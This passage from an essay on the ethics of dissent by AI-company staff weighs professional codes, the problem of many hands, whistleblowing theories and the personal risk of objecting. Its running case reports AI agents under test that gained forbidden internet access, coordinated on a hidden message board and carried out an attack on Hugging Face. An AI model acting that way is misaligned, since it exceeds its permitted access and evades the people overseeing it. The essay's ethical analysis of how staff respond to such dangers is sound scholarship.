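The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a shorter code, in which members promise to promptly disclose any factors that might endanger the public or the environment. It doesn't specify who should receive the disclosure, and the duty applies even if nobody has overruled the member. Members also promise not to retaliate against people who report violations.

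The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the most relevant to AI, since it calls for extraordinary care in identifying the risks of machine learning systems. Under the code, computing professionals must report any signs of system risks that might result in harm. If leaders don't act, whistleblowing "may be necessary", but the code also includes a warning that careless reporting can itself do harm.

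The differences would have mattered at OpenAI in May, when a team saw an agent with forbidden internet access. That was a sign of system risk, so the ACM code would have required the team to report it. The NSPE code would have required the team to notify an outside authority only if a superior had overruled its call for action, and it is unclear from OpenAI's summary whether that happened.

None of these codes legally binds AI researchers as such, because the United States has no licence for AI research. A licensed civil engineer who ignores a danger can lose the right to practise, since state licensing boards enforce rules similar to the NSPE's. The ACM and IEEE can expel a member, but an expelled researcher can keep working. Many AI researchers belong to neither society and so have never agreed to either code.

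The reason behind engineers' codes applies to AI researchers even though they aren't licensed. People with technical knowledge can see dangers that the public can't, and the public depends on them to say so. But AI researchers lack the mutual support that engineers have. An engineer who refuses to sign an unsafe plan knows that any other licensed engineer should refuse too, whereas an AI company can give the job to someone who has accepted no such rule. The codes also work best where engineers agree on what counts as dangerous, as they do on load limits for bridges. AI researchers have no equally settled standard for how secure a sandbox must be.

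### What each post requires

The duties in the table follow from the ordinary purpose of each post. A contract or company policy could add to them.

| Post | Should notice | Should report | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Whether safety information reaches the board by any route other than the chief executive | Serious concerns to the whole board | To approve a plan when managers withhold the evidence on its risks |
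| Chief executive | Whether each major risk has an owner, and whether deadlines are squeezing out tests | Serious incidents to the board, including embarrassing ones | To go ahead with what the company's own safety policy rules out |
| Head of safety | Gaps in monitoring and warning signs that recur across teams | Unresolved dangers to the chief executive, then to the board | To sign an assessment they don't believe |
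| Safety researcher | Results that contradict the company's claims about safety | Those results to everyone who relies on the research | To soften a finding to suit a release |
| Capabilities engineer | Unexpected behaviour in the systems they train or run | What happened, to safety and security staff, in terms they can understand | To run a job with a known containment fault |
| Product manager | Foreseeable harm to users, and tests nobody has done | Both to whoever decides on the launch | To launch before the required tests are finished |
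| Contractor | Faults within the contracted task | Those faults to the client | To certify work they haven't checked |

For directors, the duty to notice has some legal force. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety, which was central to the business. Directors can't meet this standard by waiting for bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, and the safety of their models is surely as central to them as food safety is to Blue Bell.

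The difference between role and leverage is clearest in the middle of the table. If a safety researcher and a capabilities engineer have equal influence and come across the same evidence, both should report it. But if neither has seen it because neither looked, only the safety researcher has failed, assuming the company assigned that search to the safety team. The engineer's duty to look covers the engineer's own systems. That duty is still broad, since OpenAI's first note on the agents' message board came from a training run.

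A head of safety may have a heavy duty and very little power. If the chief executive ignores every warning, the next one has almost no leverage, but the head of safety must still give it, because the board and the public take silence from someone in that job as reassurance. A contractor usually has little leverage too, but a much narrower role. A contractor who discovers a grave danger outside the contracted task has only the duty that anyone would have to tell somebody.

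### The problem of many hands

Responsibility is harder to assign than a table of posts suggests. Johnson points out that nobody can fully understand a program with millions of lines of code, so engineers work on pieces, and errors can enter when others put the pieces together. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the resulting difficulty the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the results.

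In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson judges each person in an organisation by their own contribution, because he thinks blaming the organisation alone either condemns all its members equally or excuses them all. He applies two tests. The causal test requires that the person's act or omission was one cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main one. The volitional test requires that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

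Some common excuses don't remove responsibility. One is that another person would have done the same thing. Thompson answers that if this excuses one person, it excuses each possible replacement in turn, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other sufficient causes. Ignorance is no excuse if it is negligent, and an executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were likely. People who say they had no choice usually mean that all their options were unpleasant.

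Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Hardly anyone could be responsible for all the damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but the people who approved pipes riskier than the company's own standards allowed are much easier to find.

This works reasonably well on the Hugging Face incident. The question of who caused the break-in has no good answer, but we can manage the narrower question of who let the tests resume in July before anyone understood what the agents were doing. A longer halt would probably have prevented the attack, and if so, the leaders who handled the crash meet the causal test. They didn't know about the message board, so their blame depends on whether they should have asked what the agents had been doing when they crashed the service. Whoever decided to leave evaluations unmonitored by default is answerable for that decision, even if they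 made it months earlier and had never heard of Hugging Face.

But Thompson concedes that the harm can exceed the sum of all the individual blame. The philosophers Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think general claims about missing responsibility are too quick. In other work, they distinguish a *responsibility void*, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from *fragmented responsibility*, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the Hugging Face incident looks fragmented. It would come closer to a void if the May team had reasonably thought the sign was minor and the July leaders had reasonably not known about it.

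Thompson would close the remaining gap by naming people in advance whose job is to watch for defects in the organisation itself and get them fixed, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. These people need both independence and inside knowledge, which tend to conflict because people learn most about an organisation by working in it and making friends there. They also shouldn't have a competing task. The federal agency that oversaw drilling in the Gulf had to promote the industry as well as regulate it, and the government later split the agency up. A frontier company would repeat the mistake if it also made its head of safety responsible for meeting launch dates.

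Naming an owner also gives junior staff an easy way to dissent. An engineer who can't show that a test is dangerous can still ask who is responsible for containing it, and can object if nobody is.

### How practitioners assign responsibility

Product managers are a good test of whether people in such chains pass responsibility along, because they sit between executives and engineers. Studies have found that software engineers see product managers as the people they must convince, and that companies' ethics specialists spend much of their time negotiating with product managers. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, later interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries about the responsible use of generative AI. The product managers tended to see themselves as upholding standards set by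 more senior managers. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had dealt with the issue. One said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this."

Engineers may defer to product managers, who defer to their own superiors, and each can sincerely believe that the decision is someone else's. Pay and promotion make this worse. One interviewee said that promotions depended heavily on shipping products, so anyone who held up a launch hurt their own prospects.

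About 77% of the survey's respondents said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge, but only 17% reported a lack of clarity about expectations or its relevance to their role. Most seem to consider responsible AI relevant to their work but seem unsure what it requires them to do. About 80% had adopted at least one responsible practice, most often protecting private data, while only 14% had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

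These figures are at best a rough guide to frontier companies. Fewer than half the survey respondents were strictly product managers, many worked in manufacturing, retail or finance, and everyone described their own conduct. Google funded the research, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees. Still, there is no obvious reason to think it is easier to tell who is responsible in a company that trains frontier models, where the systems are more complex and the pressure to ship is at least as great.

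Smith and colleagues also found that the odds of reporting each practice were roughly two to four times higher among respondents who said their leaders were committed to responsible AI. This is a correlation, and careful companies may simply attract careful leaders. But one interviewee gave a plausible explanation, which is that when leaders make clear that they expect care, everyone else feels free to raise concerns.

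## How personal risk limits the duty, and how the two are weighed

Where leaders don't welcome concerns, raising one can be dangerous. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that 57–67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Anyone who thinks there is a duty to object therefore has to explain how much risk a person must accept. Philosophers have mostly discussed this for whistleblowing, the riskiest form of dissent, and some of their best-known theories leave out the whistleblower's own losses.

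### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for engineers who know that a product is dangerous. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes it. Going public is permitted under three conditions:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The engineer has told their superiors.
3. If the superiors did nothing satisfactory, the engineer has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

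Going public is obligatory only if two more conditions hold:

4. The engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the company is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

De George's fifth condition makes likely success necessary for a duty. It sets a minimum probability regardless of how much harm is at stake, though it does seem harsh to require someone to wreck their career for nothing. Suppose one disclosure has a 90% chance of preventing a single death, and another has a 10% chance of preventing a thousand. The condition could require the first and not the second, although the second would save a hundred lives on average. AI dissenters can often offer only a small chance of preventing something very bad.

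The fourth condition is also hard to meet in AI, where reasonable and impartial observers disagree about what is dangerous. So under De George's rule, AI staff would sometimes be permitted to go public but rarely required to. Even permission could come too late. In the Hugging Face incident, only about a week passed between the crash of OpenAI's internal service and the attack, leaving little time to take a complaint to the board.

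None of the five conditions mentions what the engineer would lose. Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, complains that De George's line between permitted and required disclosure doesn't depend on the employee. Later restatements take some account of personal risk. In the version in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, the whistleblower needn't try every internal procedure if doing so would put other people or "her own safety" at too much risk, and disclosure should be likely to prevent the harm "at reasonable cost". Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* describes the standard theory as a duty to prevent serious harm to others when doing so costs oneself little. Neither explains what counts as a reasonable cost or a small one.

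### Complicity and office

If the duty exists only when success is likely and the personal harm is small, most of the famous whistleblowers had no duty, because they suffered heavily and often failed. In 1996 the philosopher Michael Davis argued that this makes the standard theory paradoxical. He added that some whistleblowers speak when there is no harm left to prevent, as the engineer Roger Boisjoly did when he testified about the space shuttle Challenger after its crew had died.

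Davis proposed a *complicity theory* instead. *Speaking Truth to Power?* (Jing, 2024) summarises it as the view that members of an organisation ought to disclose its wrongdoing if disclosure would keep them from being complicit, and that complicity is wrong whatever its consequences. In Davis's version, the duty falls on people who joined the organisation voluntarily, learned of the wrong through their work, and justifiably believe their work will contribute to it unless they speak. They have this duty even if they don't expect to succeed, and the theory has no exemption for those who would lose a great deal.

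Defenders of the standard theory reply that De George's conditions were meant to be sufficient for a duty, not necessary, so Boisjoly may have had a duty to testify on other grounds. They also point out that testimony could prevent a false official record of the accident, which would have been a harm in itself.

The complicity theory explains why an engineer who built a dangerous system has more to answer for than a bystander who only heard about it. It is less convincing as a general theory of dissent. Under it, a professor or voter who isn't complicit would have no duty to object, however easily they could help. An employee could escape most of the complicity by resigning silently, which would leave the danger unchanged. And an engineer who would have to leave the country after losing the job would have the same duty as a rich colleague who did the same work.

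In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), Ceva and Bocchiola argue that whistleblowing is a duty of office when it is part of an organisation's practices of public accountability. They think whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. As Jing explains their reasoning, the roles in an organisation depend on one another, so one member's wrongdoing is a failure of the whole, and reporting it is how the organisation corrects itself. For example, an internal investigator who reports corruption is doing their job. In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), Ceva and Bocchiola suggest using this view alongside the older one, in which whistleblowing is an extraordinary act of conscience. Santoro (2023) adds that officeholders in a hierarchy differ in their power to counteract unjust practices, and so in their responsibility.

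This approach is attractive partly because it treats the personal risk of reporting as something a company can change. If reporting is routine, it needn't take courage. Jing objects that the approach relies on organisations that are already transparent and well run, and gives intelligence agencies as examples of organisations that aren't. Frontier companies are probably somewhere in between, since they have safety teams and reporting channels but keep much of their research secret. If the channels fail, Ceva and Bocchiola's theory seems to make further dissent praiseworthy but optional. That is much too lenient for people who would lose only a few hours by dissenting, though it is sensible for those who would lose everything.

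Bouville is more sceptical about duties that require large sacrifices. You could sell your house and all your belongings, send the money to starving people, and save more lives than any whistleblower has. Hardly anyone does this, so Bouville thinks people who demand ruinous sacrifices of whistleblowers are holding others to a rule they don't follow themselves. Bouville also thinks employees act in bad faith when they say they have a duty to their families to keep their careers but mean that they don't want to lose those careers. One way to meet both complaints is to let people count their own interests openly, up to a limit.

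### Scheffler's limit as a formula

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler developed such a limit as a change to consequentialism, the view that people must always bring about the best overall outcome, however much they lose by it. *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (Scheffler, 1994) adds an *agent-centred prerogative*, a permission to give one's own interests more weight than other people's. *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (Kagan, 1984) restates the idea with a multiplier, *M*. A person may do what they prefer unless there is a better alternative and passing it up would make others lose more than *M* times what the person would lose by choosing it.

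Applied to dissent, a person may decline to object when

M × C ≥ G

and must object when G is greater than M × C. The terms are:

- *C*, the personal cost: how much worse off the person should expect to be if they object than if they don't, allowing for the chance that each loss never happens.
- *G*, the expected good of objecting: how much better off everyone else should expect to be. This is roughly the person's leverage (the reduction in the chance that the practice continues) multiplied by the harm to expect if it does continue. Any harm that the objection does to others, such as colleagues who lose their jobs, comes off the total.
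- *M*, the multiplier: how many times more heavily the person may count their own losses than other people's. If M is 1, the formula gives the same answers as consequentialism. If M were infinite, it would permit complete selfishness.

Silence is permissible only if it passes this test against every better alternative, including those that carry little personal risk. An engineer may be free not to call a newspaper, because that would end their career, but still be required to message the security team. When the formula permits silence, the person may still object, and doing so is supererogatory, or beyond what duty requires. Whistleblowing can therefore be mandatory for people who would lose little and heroic for people who would lose a lot, which answers another of Bouville's complaints, that it can't be both.

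Scheffler doesn't give M a value. Kagan observes that most people think they needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, which implies that M is fairly large. Without a firmer estimate, the formula is more useful for comparing people than for proving that a particular person must object.

Kagan's main objection is that the formula depends on how much others lose, but not on who causes the loss. An M large enough to let someone keep $10,000 instead of saving a stranger would apparently also let them kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. By the same reasoning, if an engineer at an AI company may keep quiet about a dangerous test to protect their salary, they may also run the test to protect it.

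Scheffler replies that the two losses in Kagan's example are very different. A person who kills for an inheritance also suffers horror and shame and risks prison, so giving up the $10,000 is hardly a sacrifice. Scheffler adds that if people generally harmed others for gain, the results would be far worse than if they generally failed to rescue strangers, and considers whether this could justify a rule against all such harming. The first point doesn't help much with the engineer, who may feel no horror at running a test and could lose the same job by refusing to run it as by protesting against it. The rule is more promising because it would let the prerogative cover failures to object but apply a stricter standard to taking part in the dangerous practice.

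A person's job can also reduce M. Scheffler suggests in a footnote that people who voluntarily take on an obligation ordinarily give up the right to count their own interests more heavily than those of the people they owe it to. M would then be about 1 for a safety researcher whose job is to report bad results, at least for reporting them inside the company. It is less clear that the researcher has given up this right with respect to the public, unless they have accepted a professional code that puts the public first.

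### Measuring what a person would lose

Personal cost is hard to compare between people of very different means. Suppose that by objecting, a chief scientist would lose $20 million of a $100 million fortune, and a safety researcher would lose $400,000 of $500,000. The chief scientist's loss is 50 times larger in dollars but only a quarter as large as a share of wealth (20% against 80%). If the chief scientist has five times the researcher's leverage, who has the stronger duty depends on which measure we use. The researcher would do ten times as much good per dollar lost, but the chief scientist would do twenty times as much for each percent of wealth lost.

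The share of wealth lost is the better guide here, because a person with $80 million left can live much as before, while a person with $100,000 left may have to sell a house. Young's parameter of privilege rests on a similar idea. But the share lost is misleading in other cases. A graduate with $200 in the bank who spends $100 on a train ticket to a protest loses half their wealth but will earn it back within days.

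Scheffler avoids both measures by defining cost as how far the action damages the person's interests, of which money is only one part. Scheffler notes that giving up something one already has usually hurts more than going without something one hasn't yet acquired. By that standard, losing a home is worse than missing out on a bonus of the same value. The definition can also include the loss of a right of residence, which can't be measured as a share of anything. Its weakness is that the damage can't be calculated from a bank statement, and people deciding whether to take a risk are tempted to overestimate it.

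People can also increase how much they stand to lose by objecting. A researcher who takes on a mortgage that only a frontier company's salary can pay has a lot to lose. The loss is real once the mortgage exists, so it seems wrong to ignore it. But someone who foresaw that they might need to object had some reason to keep their expenses down, just as a manager has a reason not to avoid bad news.

### Five people, with invented numbers

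Suppose five people are each deciding whether to object publicly to the same unsafe practice. All the numbers here are invented. One point of harm is about as bad as an average worker losing a month's pay, and the practice will do 10,000 points of harm to other people if it continues.

| Person | Leverage | Expected good (G) | Personal cost (C) | G ÷ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist | 20% | 2,000 | 50 | 40 |
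| Mid-level safety researcher | 4% | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| Engineer on a work visa | 2% | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Tenured professor | 1% | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Voter | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 |

The chief scientist would lose their position, some friends and their life's work, but would still be financially secure. The researcher would be out of work for a while and then have a worse job. The engineer would lose both the job and the right to stay in the country. The professor might lose access to the company's data. The voter would spend an afternoon reading about the issue and writing to a legislator.

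A person must object when G ÷ C is greater than M, so the last column shows how large M would have to be to excuse each of them. The three ways of ranking the five people disagree:

| Rank | By leverage alone | By cost alone (lowest first) | By the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chief scientist | Voter | Professor |
| 2 | Safety researcher | Professor | Chief scientist |
| 3 | Engineer | Safety researcher | Safety researcher |
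| 4 | Professor | Chief scientist | Voter |
| 5 | Voter | Engineer | Engineer |

If M is 8, the professor, the chief scientist and the researcher must object, and the other two may decline. If M is 20, only the professor and the chief scientist must. If M is 1, all five must, including the engineer who would have to leave the country.

Changing M or the harm at stake affects how many of the people listed have the duty, but not their order in the last column. A change in the harm keeps the order the same because it multiplies everyone's expected good by the same factor. With M at 8, halving the harm would excuse the researcher, while multiplying it by ten would excuse no one.

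Other assumptions do change the order. The professor's lead is narrow and would disappear if the personal risk were 3 points instead of 2. The voter would tie for first with ten times the leverage and come last with a tenth of it. The voter's place is close to a guess, because it's hard to see how anyone could measure one voter's influence on an AI company that precisely.

The engineer's duty depends on who else knows about the fault. If only the engineer has seen it, and revealing it would have a 30% chance of stopping the practice, the engineer's ratio rises from 2 to 30. Until the engineer tells someone, nobody else on the list can object to the fault, so their leverage over it is zero. The form of dissent matters even more. If a private message to the security team had a 1% chance of stopping the practice, and the engineer lost only one point by sending it, its ratio would be 100, higher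 than any in the table, even though the engineer's duty to protest publicly is the weakest.

The professor ranks first because no moderate value of M would excuse them from objecting, but the chief scientist's objection would do twenty times as much good. Someone with time to persuade only one of the two should talk to the chief scientist.

### If the stakes are human extinction

For objectors who believe that AI development could kill everyone, the expected good of objecting can become so large that no personal cost matters. Suppose a practice adds one chance in a thousand of human extinction, and one employee's objection has one chance in ten thousand of stopping the practice. With about eight billion people alive, the objection would save 800 lives on average, without counting future generations. Suppose also that M is just large enough to let someone keep $10,000 instead of saving one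 stranger. Counting only money, the employee would have to object even at a cost of nearly $8 million. Hardly any engineer has that much to lose, so personal risk would excuse almost nobody.

Scheffler would accept part of this result. Nearly every moral theory except egoism implies that people must set aside their own projects if things get bad enough, and theories differ only about how bad that is. Requiring a well-paid researcher to give up the pay to reduce a real risk of extinction isn't obviously absurd. But the formula would also require the researcher to accept prison or death for the same reduction in risk, which seems wrong.

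That suggests adding a cap. Scheffler asks in a footnote whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can't require them however high the stakes, and leaves the question open. If there are such sacrifices, they plausibly include losing one's life or liberty, and perhaps deportation to a dangerous country, but not losing a bonus. With a cap, very high stakes would extend the duty to many more people who risk only money and status, but would not extend it to anyone risking a loss above the cap. A cap is somewhat arbitrary, because the formula could require someone to accept a loss just below it but not a slightly larger one.

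*A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) proposes a different repair, a prerogative that doesn't relate costs and values by a fixed proportion. M might, for example, be 5 for a lost weekend and 5,000 for a lost career. This would make the cap less abrupt, but for any finite M, a large enough harm would still outweigh the personal cost.

A more practical reply is that the expected good of objecting depends on leverage as well as stakes, and most people can't tell whether their chance of making a difference is one in ten thousand or one in ten million. They may not know whether objecting would reduce the risk at all, since a resignation might put someone more careless in charge of a safety team. A calculation that multiplies an enormous harm by a largely made-up probability shouldn't settle whether someone has to ruin themselves.

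This reply helps junior staff more than senior staff. A chief scientist who could delay a model by refusing to approve it has leverage that isn't tiny or especially hard to estimate. If that scientist believes there is a serious risk of extinction and would lose only money and status by objecting, neither a cap nor doubts about small probabilities is much of an excuse for not objecting.

### If the employer threatens retaliation

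If personal cost can cancel the duty to object, an employer can cancel that duty by raising the cost, and the employers who treat dissenters worst would have the fewest employees with a duty to dissent. In the example, with M at 8, the chief scientist must object unless the cost reaches 250 points, five times its current level. The researcher's duty disappears at 50 points, only 10 above the researcher's current cost, and a company might add those 10 points by hinting at a bad reference.

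Losses that an employer imposes wrongfully should still count against the duty to object, because the employee has to bear them. A researcher who loses their salary has just as much trouble paying the rent whether the dismissal was fair or not, and ignoring that loss would place the burden of the threat on its victim. Similarly, a bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint has an excuse even though the robber had no right to threaten them.

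The robber has no excuse, though, and neither does the employer. A company that silences staff with threats remains responsible for the danger, and it has also wronged the people it threatened. *Objectionable Obligations* argues that a person can be bound to do something and still have a moral complaint about being bound, because the obligation comes from an injustice. In the example, the chief scientist who stands to lose twice as much because of a threat must still object, but has a legitimate grievance about the size of that loss.

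A frontier company can frighten an engineer far more easily than a tenured professor or a legislator. If a threat excuses the engineer from objecting, the people who can act safely have more reason to ask what is going on, and a threat that becomes known is evidence that something may be wrong. Colleagues may be able to object to the threat even when they don't know enough to object to the test. But outsiders often depend on the engineer's information, so a threat that silences the engineer can leave nobody able to object.

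Protecting the engineer's job might not be enough to solve this. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) mathematically models whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, an employer is more likely to act on a report if the whistleblower's colleagues support it. Colleagues who are implicated in the wrongdoing have a reason to withhold support, and the more power managers have over their careers, the less implicated those colleagues need to be for support to collapse completely. Protecting the whistleblower's job doesn't change this, because it doesn't protect the colleagues. Heavier legal liability for the employer doesn't restore support either if exposure is unlikely.

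These results come from a model and apply only to wrongs that aren't serious enough for outsiders to verify. But in the model, a threat to everyone's career raises the whistleblower's personal risk and also lowers their leverage, because nobody else will confirm the story. The simple version of the formula misses this link between risk and leverage. An AI company that wanted its staff to report problems would have to protect the people who back up a report as well as the person who makes it.

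The risk of retaliation also counts against turning the duty into law. In *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle*, Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010) think a positive moral duty to blow the whistle may be defensible, but argue that legislating it isn't feasible because the law would have to specify who should know what, minimise the risk to the whistleblower, and deal adequately with mistaken concerns, and none of these conditions is met. If a government punished silence without reducing the risk, an engineer would have to choose between being punished by the employer for speaking up and being punished by the state for staying silent.

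### Who can object most cheaply

So far each of the five people has decided separately. If one objection would be enough, it makes sense for the person who would risk the least to make it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a similar idea for accidents in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued, roughly, that the law should place the cost of an accident on the *least-cost avoider*, the party who could have prevented it most cheaply. If a carmaker could fit a better brake for $20, and a driver would have to spend $200 to be equally safe, the carmaker should pay for the crash, because it will then have a reason to fit the brake.

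The company is usually the least-cost avoider of an unsafe AI practice. Postponing a test for three weeks burdens it much less than a dispute over the test would burden everyone involved. The least-cost avoider principle becomes relevant to dissent when the company won't act.

For the five people, the sensible reading is to choose the person with the lowest personal risk per percentage point of leverage. That figure is 2 points for the professor, 2.5 for the chief scientist, 10 for the researcher, 20 for the voter and 50 for the engineer, which is the same ranking the formula gives. Choosing by lowest personal risk alone would pick the voter, who can't prevent anything alone.

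Calabresi's approach also suggests separating who acts from who bears the losses. If the engineer has by far the best evidence, the total loss might be smallest if the engineer speaks and the others cover the engineer's losses. If a legal fund and a job offer reduced the engineer's loss from 100 points to 20, the engineer's ratio would rise from 2 to 10, equal to the researcher's. Money can't easily replace a visa, but an employer elsewhere might be able to by sponsoring a new one.

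The drawback is that minimising the total personal risk can distribute it unfairly. A professor with tenure and a good reputation may be the person with the least to lose by objecting to every dangerous practice that arises over thirty years. At some point the professor could reasonably ask why other people never have to object.

### Fair shares, and taking up the slack

A person's *fair share* of a common burden is what they would have to bear if everyone did their part. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy argues that nobody is required to do more than that. On his view, doing more because others do less (*taking up the slack*) is generous but optional.

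*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley, 2023) uses an example about drowning children to examine the dispute. If two adults could each easily save one of two children, and one adult walks away, Murphy's principle implies that the other may save just one child and then leave. Murphy accepts this implication, but most people would find it hard to believe.

David Miller, whose theory of remedial responsibility gives some weight to the capacity to help, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In Miller's view, responsibility for a neglected share stays with the person who neglected it and doesn't pass to those who have already done theirs. L. J. Cohen worried that if everyone knows conscientious people must do the shares others neglect, anyone tempted to do nothing can rely on them.

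Anja Karnein replies that what people owe to a victim is separate from their relationship to others who share the duty. The second child's claim to be saved doesn't get weaker because another adult behaved badly. Karnein agrees that the rescuer's extra burden is unfair and that the person who walked away is still responsible, but thinks the rescuer should settle that with that person, perhaps by seeking compensation. Joe Horton takes a position in between, in which the unfairness counts against the duty, and counts more as the slack grows.

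Finley mostly sides with Karnein. People who shirk a rescue "dump" their burden on others, which wrongs both the victims and the rescuers. Finley answers Cohen by distinguishing two senses of "expect". We can predict that others will do nothing, which increases what the rest of us have to do. But we can still demand that they do their part, so they remain at fault even if somebody else steps in.

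Karnein and Finley have the stronger argument when the burden is modest. The public's claim to be safe from a dangerous AI system is just as strong when half the safety team stays silent. Murphy and Miller are right that this is unfair to the other half. Neither point settles how much of the silent members' share a person must take on, a question Finley deliberately leaves aside. Scheffler's formula can supply a limit, since it applies to the whole burden the person now faces, including the part added by others' failure to act.

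Suppose 100 employees know about a dangerous practice. If all of them sign a letter of protest, the company can't punish them all, and each loses 1 point. If only ten sign, each can expect to lose 15. Under Murphy's principle, the ten need not risk more than 1 point, so in practice they need not sign. Under Karnein's, they should sign anyway. The formula would excuse any of them for whom 15 points multiplied by M is at least as great as the expected good. A letter with ten names also has less leverage than one with a hundred, so the silence of the other ninety weakens the duty as well as making it riskier to fulfill.

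Each of those ninety could say that one more signature wouldn't have made the ten any safer. Finley considers the same excuse in a case where six children are drowning and each of three swimmers can save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three, and the other two save none. Either idle swimmer can say that helping alone would have changed nothing for the one who worked, since two swimmers would have had to save three children each to rescue all six. Finley answers, following Alvin Goldman's work on voting, that a person can contribute to a result without being decisive. Each idle swimmer's inaction helped push the burden onto the one who worked, just as each vote for a winning candidate helps elect them.

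Shares of the duty to dissent needn't be equal. In Finley's account, what each rescuer must do depends on their abilities, the size of the need, the sacrifice that morality can reasonably require of them, and how much others can be expected to do. A swimmer who can save two children as easily as another can save one should save two. Likewise, the chief scientist has a larger share of the duty than the researcher, and a chief scientist who stays silent leaves more of it to others. If the researcher then speaks out and loses the job, on Karnein's view the researcher has a claim against the silent colleagues, who might meet it by contributing to legal fees or helping the researcher find work.

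Someone for whom objecting alone is too risky may still be able to object with others. Van Goozen (2023) makes this point about states considering a military intervention to protect people abroad. If an intervention is too risky or expensive for one state, that state could perhaps ask others to join. Similarly, an engineer could ask a few trusted colleagues whether they would sign a joint message. One of them might tell a manager, but that risk is usually far smaller than the risk of objecting alone.

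## Who objected in defence and engineering projects, and what it cost them

The example gave exact figures for the leverage and losses of imaginary people such as the chief scientist and the professor, but real objectors have had to guess at both. Five American episodes between 1944 and 1986 are documented well enough to compare what the objectors could change, what they stood to lose and what happened to them.

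### The atomic bomb

During the Second World War, the US Army's Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 that danger had faded, and some worried instead that the United States would use the bomb on Japanese cities without warning and set off a nuclear arms race.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, objected by leaving without telling colleagues why, which in Hirschman's terms is exit without voice. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it became clear that Germany had given up its own bomb, Rotblat asked to go home. One physicist's departure was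 unlikely to slow the work much. It might have made colleagues think had they known his reasons, but the intelligence chief insisted that he tell nobody, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Leaving was still risky. The intelligence chief had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat had in fact been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with his superior's permission but against a security rule. He escaped the accusation because the agents had recorded dates and conversations that he could easily disprove. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944, and a box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the way. He moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project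 on moral grounds.

Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no moral qualms. Of those who did, some stayed to see whether the bomb would work, some because they expected it to save American lives, and some because they feared for their careers. Only the last group stayed because of personal risk, so most of the scientists would probably have stayed at Los Alamos even if leaving had been safer.

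In June 1945, a committee of seven at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent Washington a secret report opposing a surprise atomic attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said the scientists had a duty to speak because they were a small group aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". It proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island instead, because a surprise attack could destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control such weapons. Military censors inked out parts of every copy.

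A panel of four more senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, had much more influence because it officially advised the government's committee on the bomb. The Science Panel (1945) recommended telling the main Allied powers about the weapon before using it, but saw no acceptable alternative to using it in the war. The scientists with the most leverage had considered a demonstration and disagreed with the idea, so they did not keep quiet out of fear.

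The physicist Leo Szilard then tried to reach President Truman. He had helped start the project by drafting the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. In his cover letter of 4 July 1945 to colleagues at other sites, Szilard made an argument close to the proposal about leverage and personal risk. He pointed out that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although protest could have cost them their lives. The bomb scientists had less excuse for staying silent because they risked only their superiors' displeasure.

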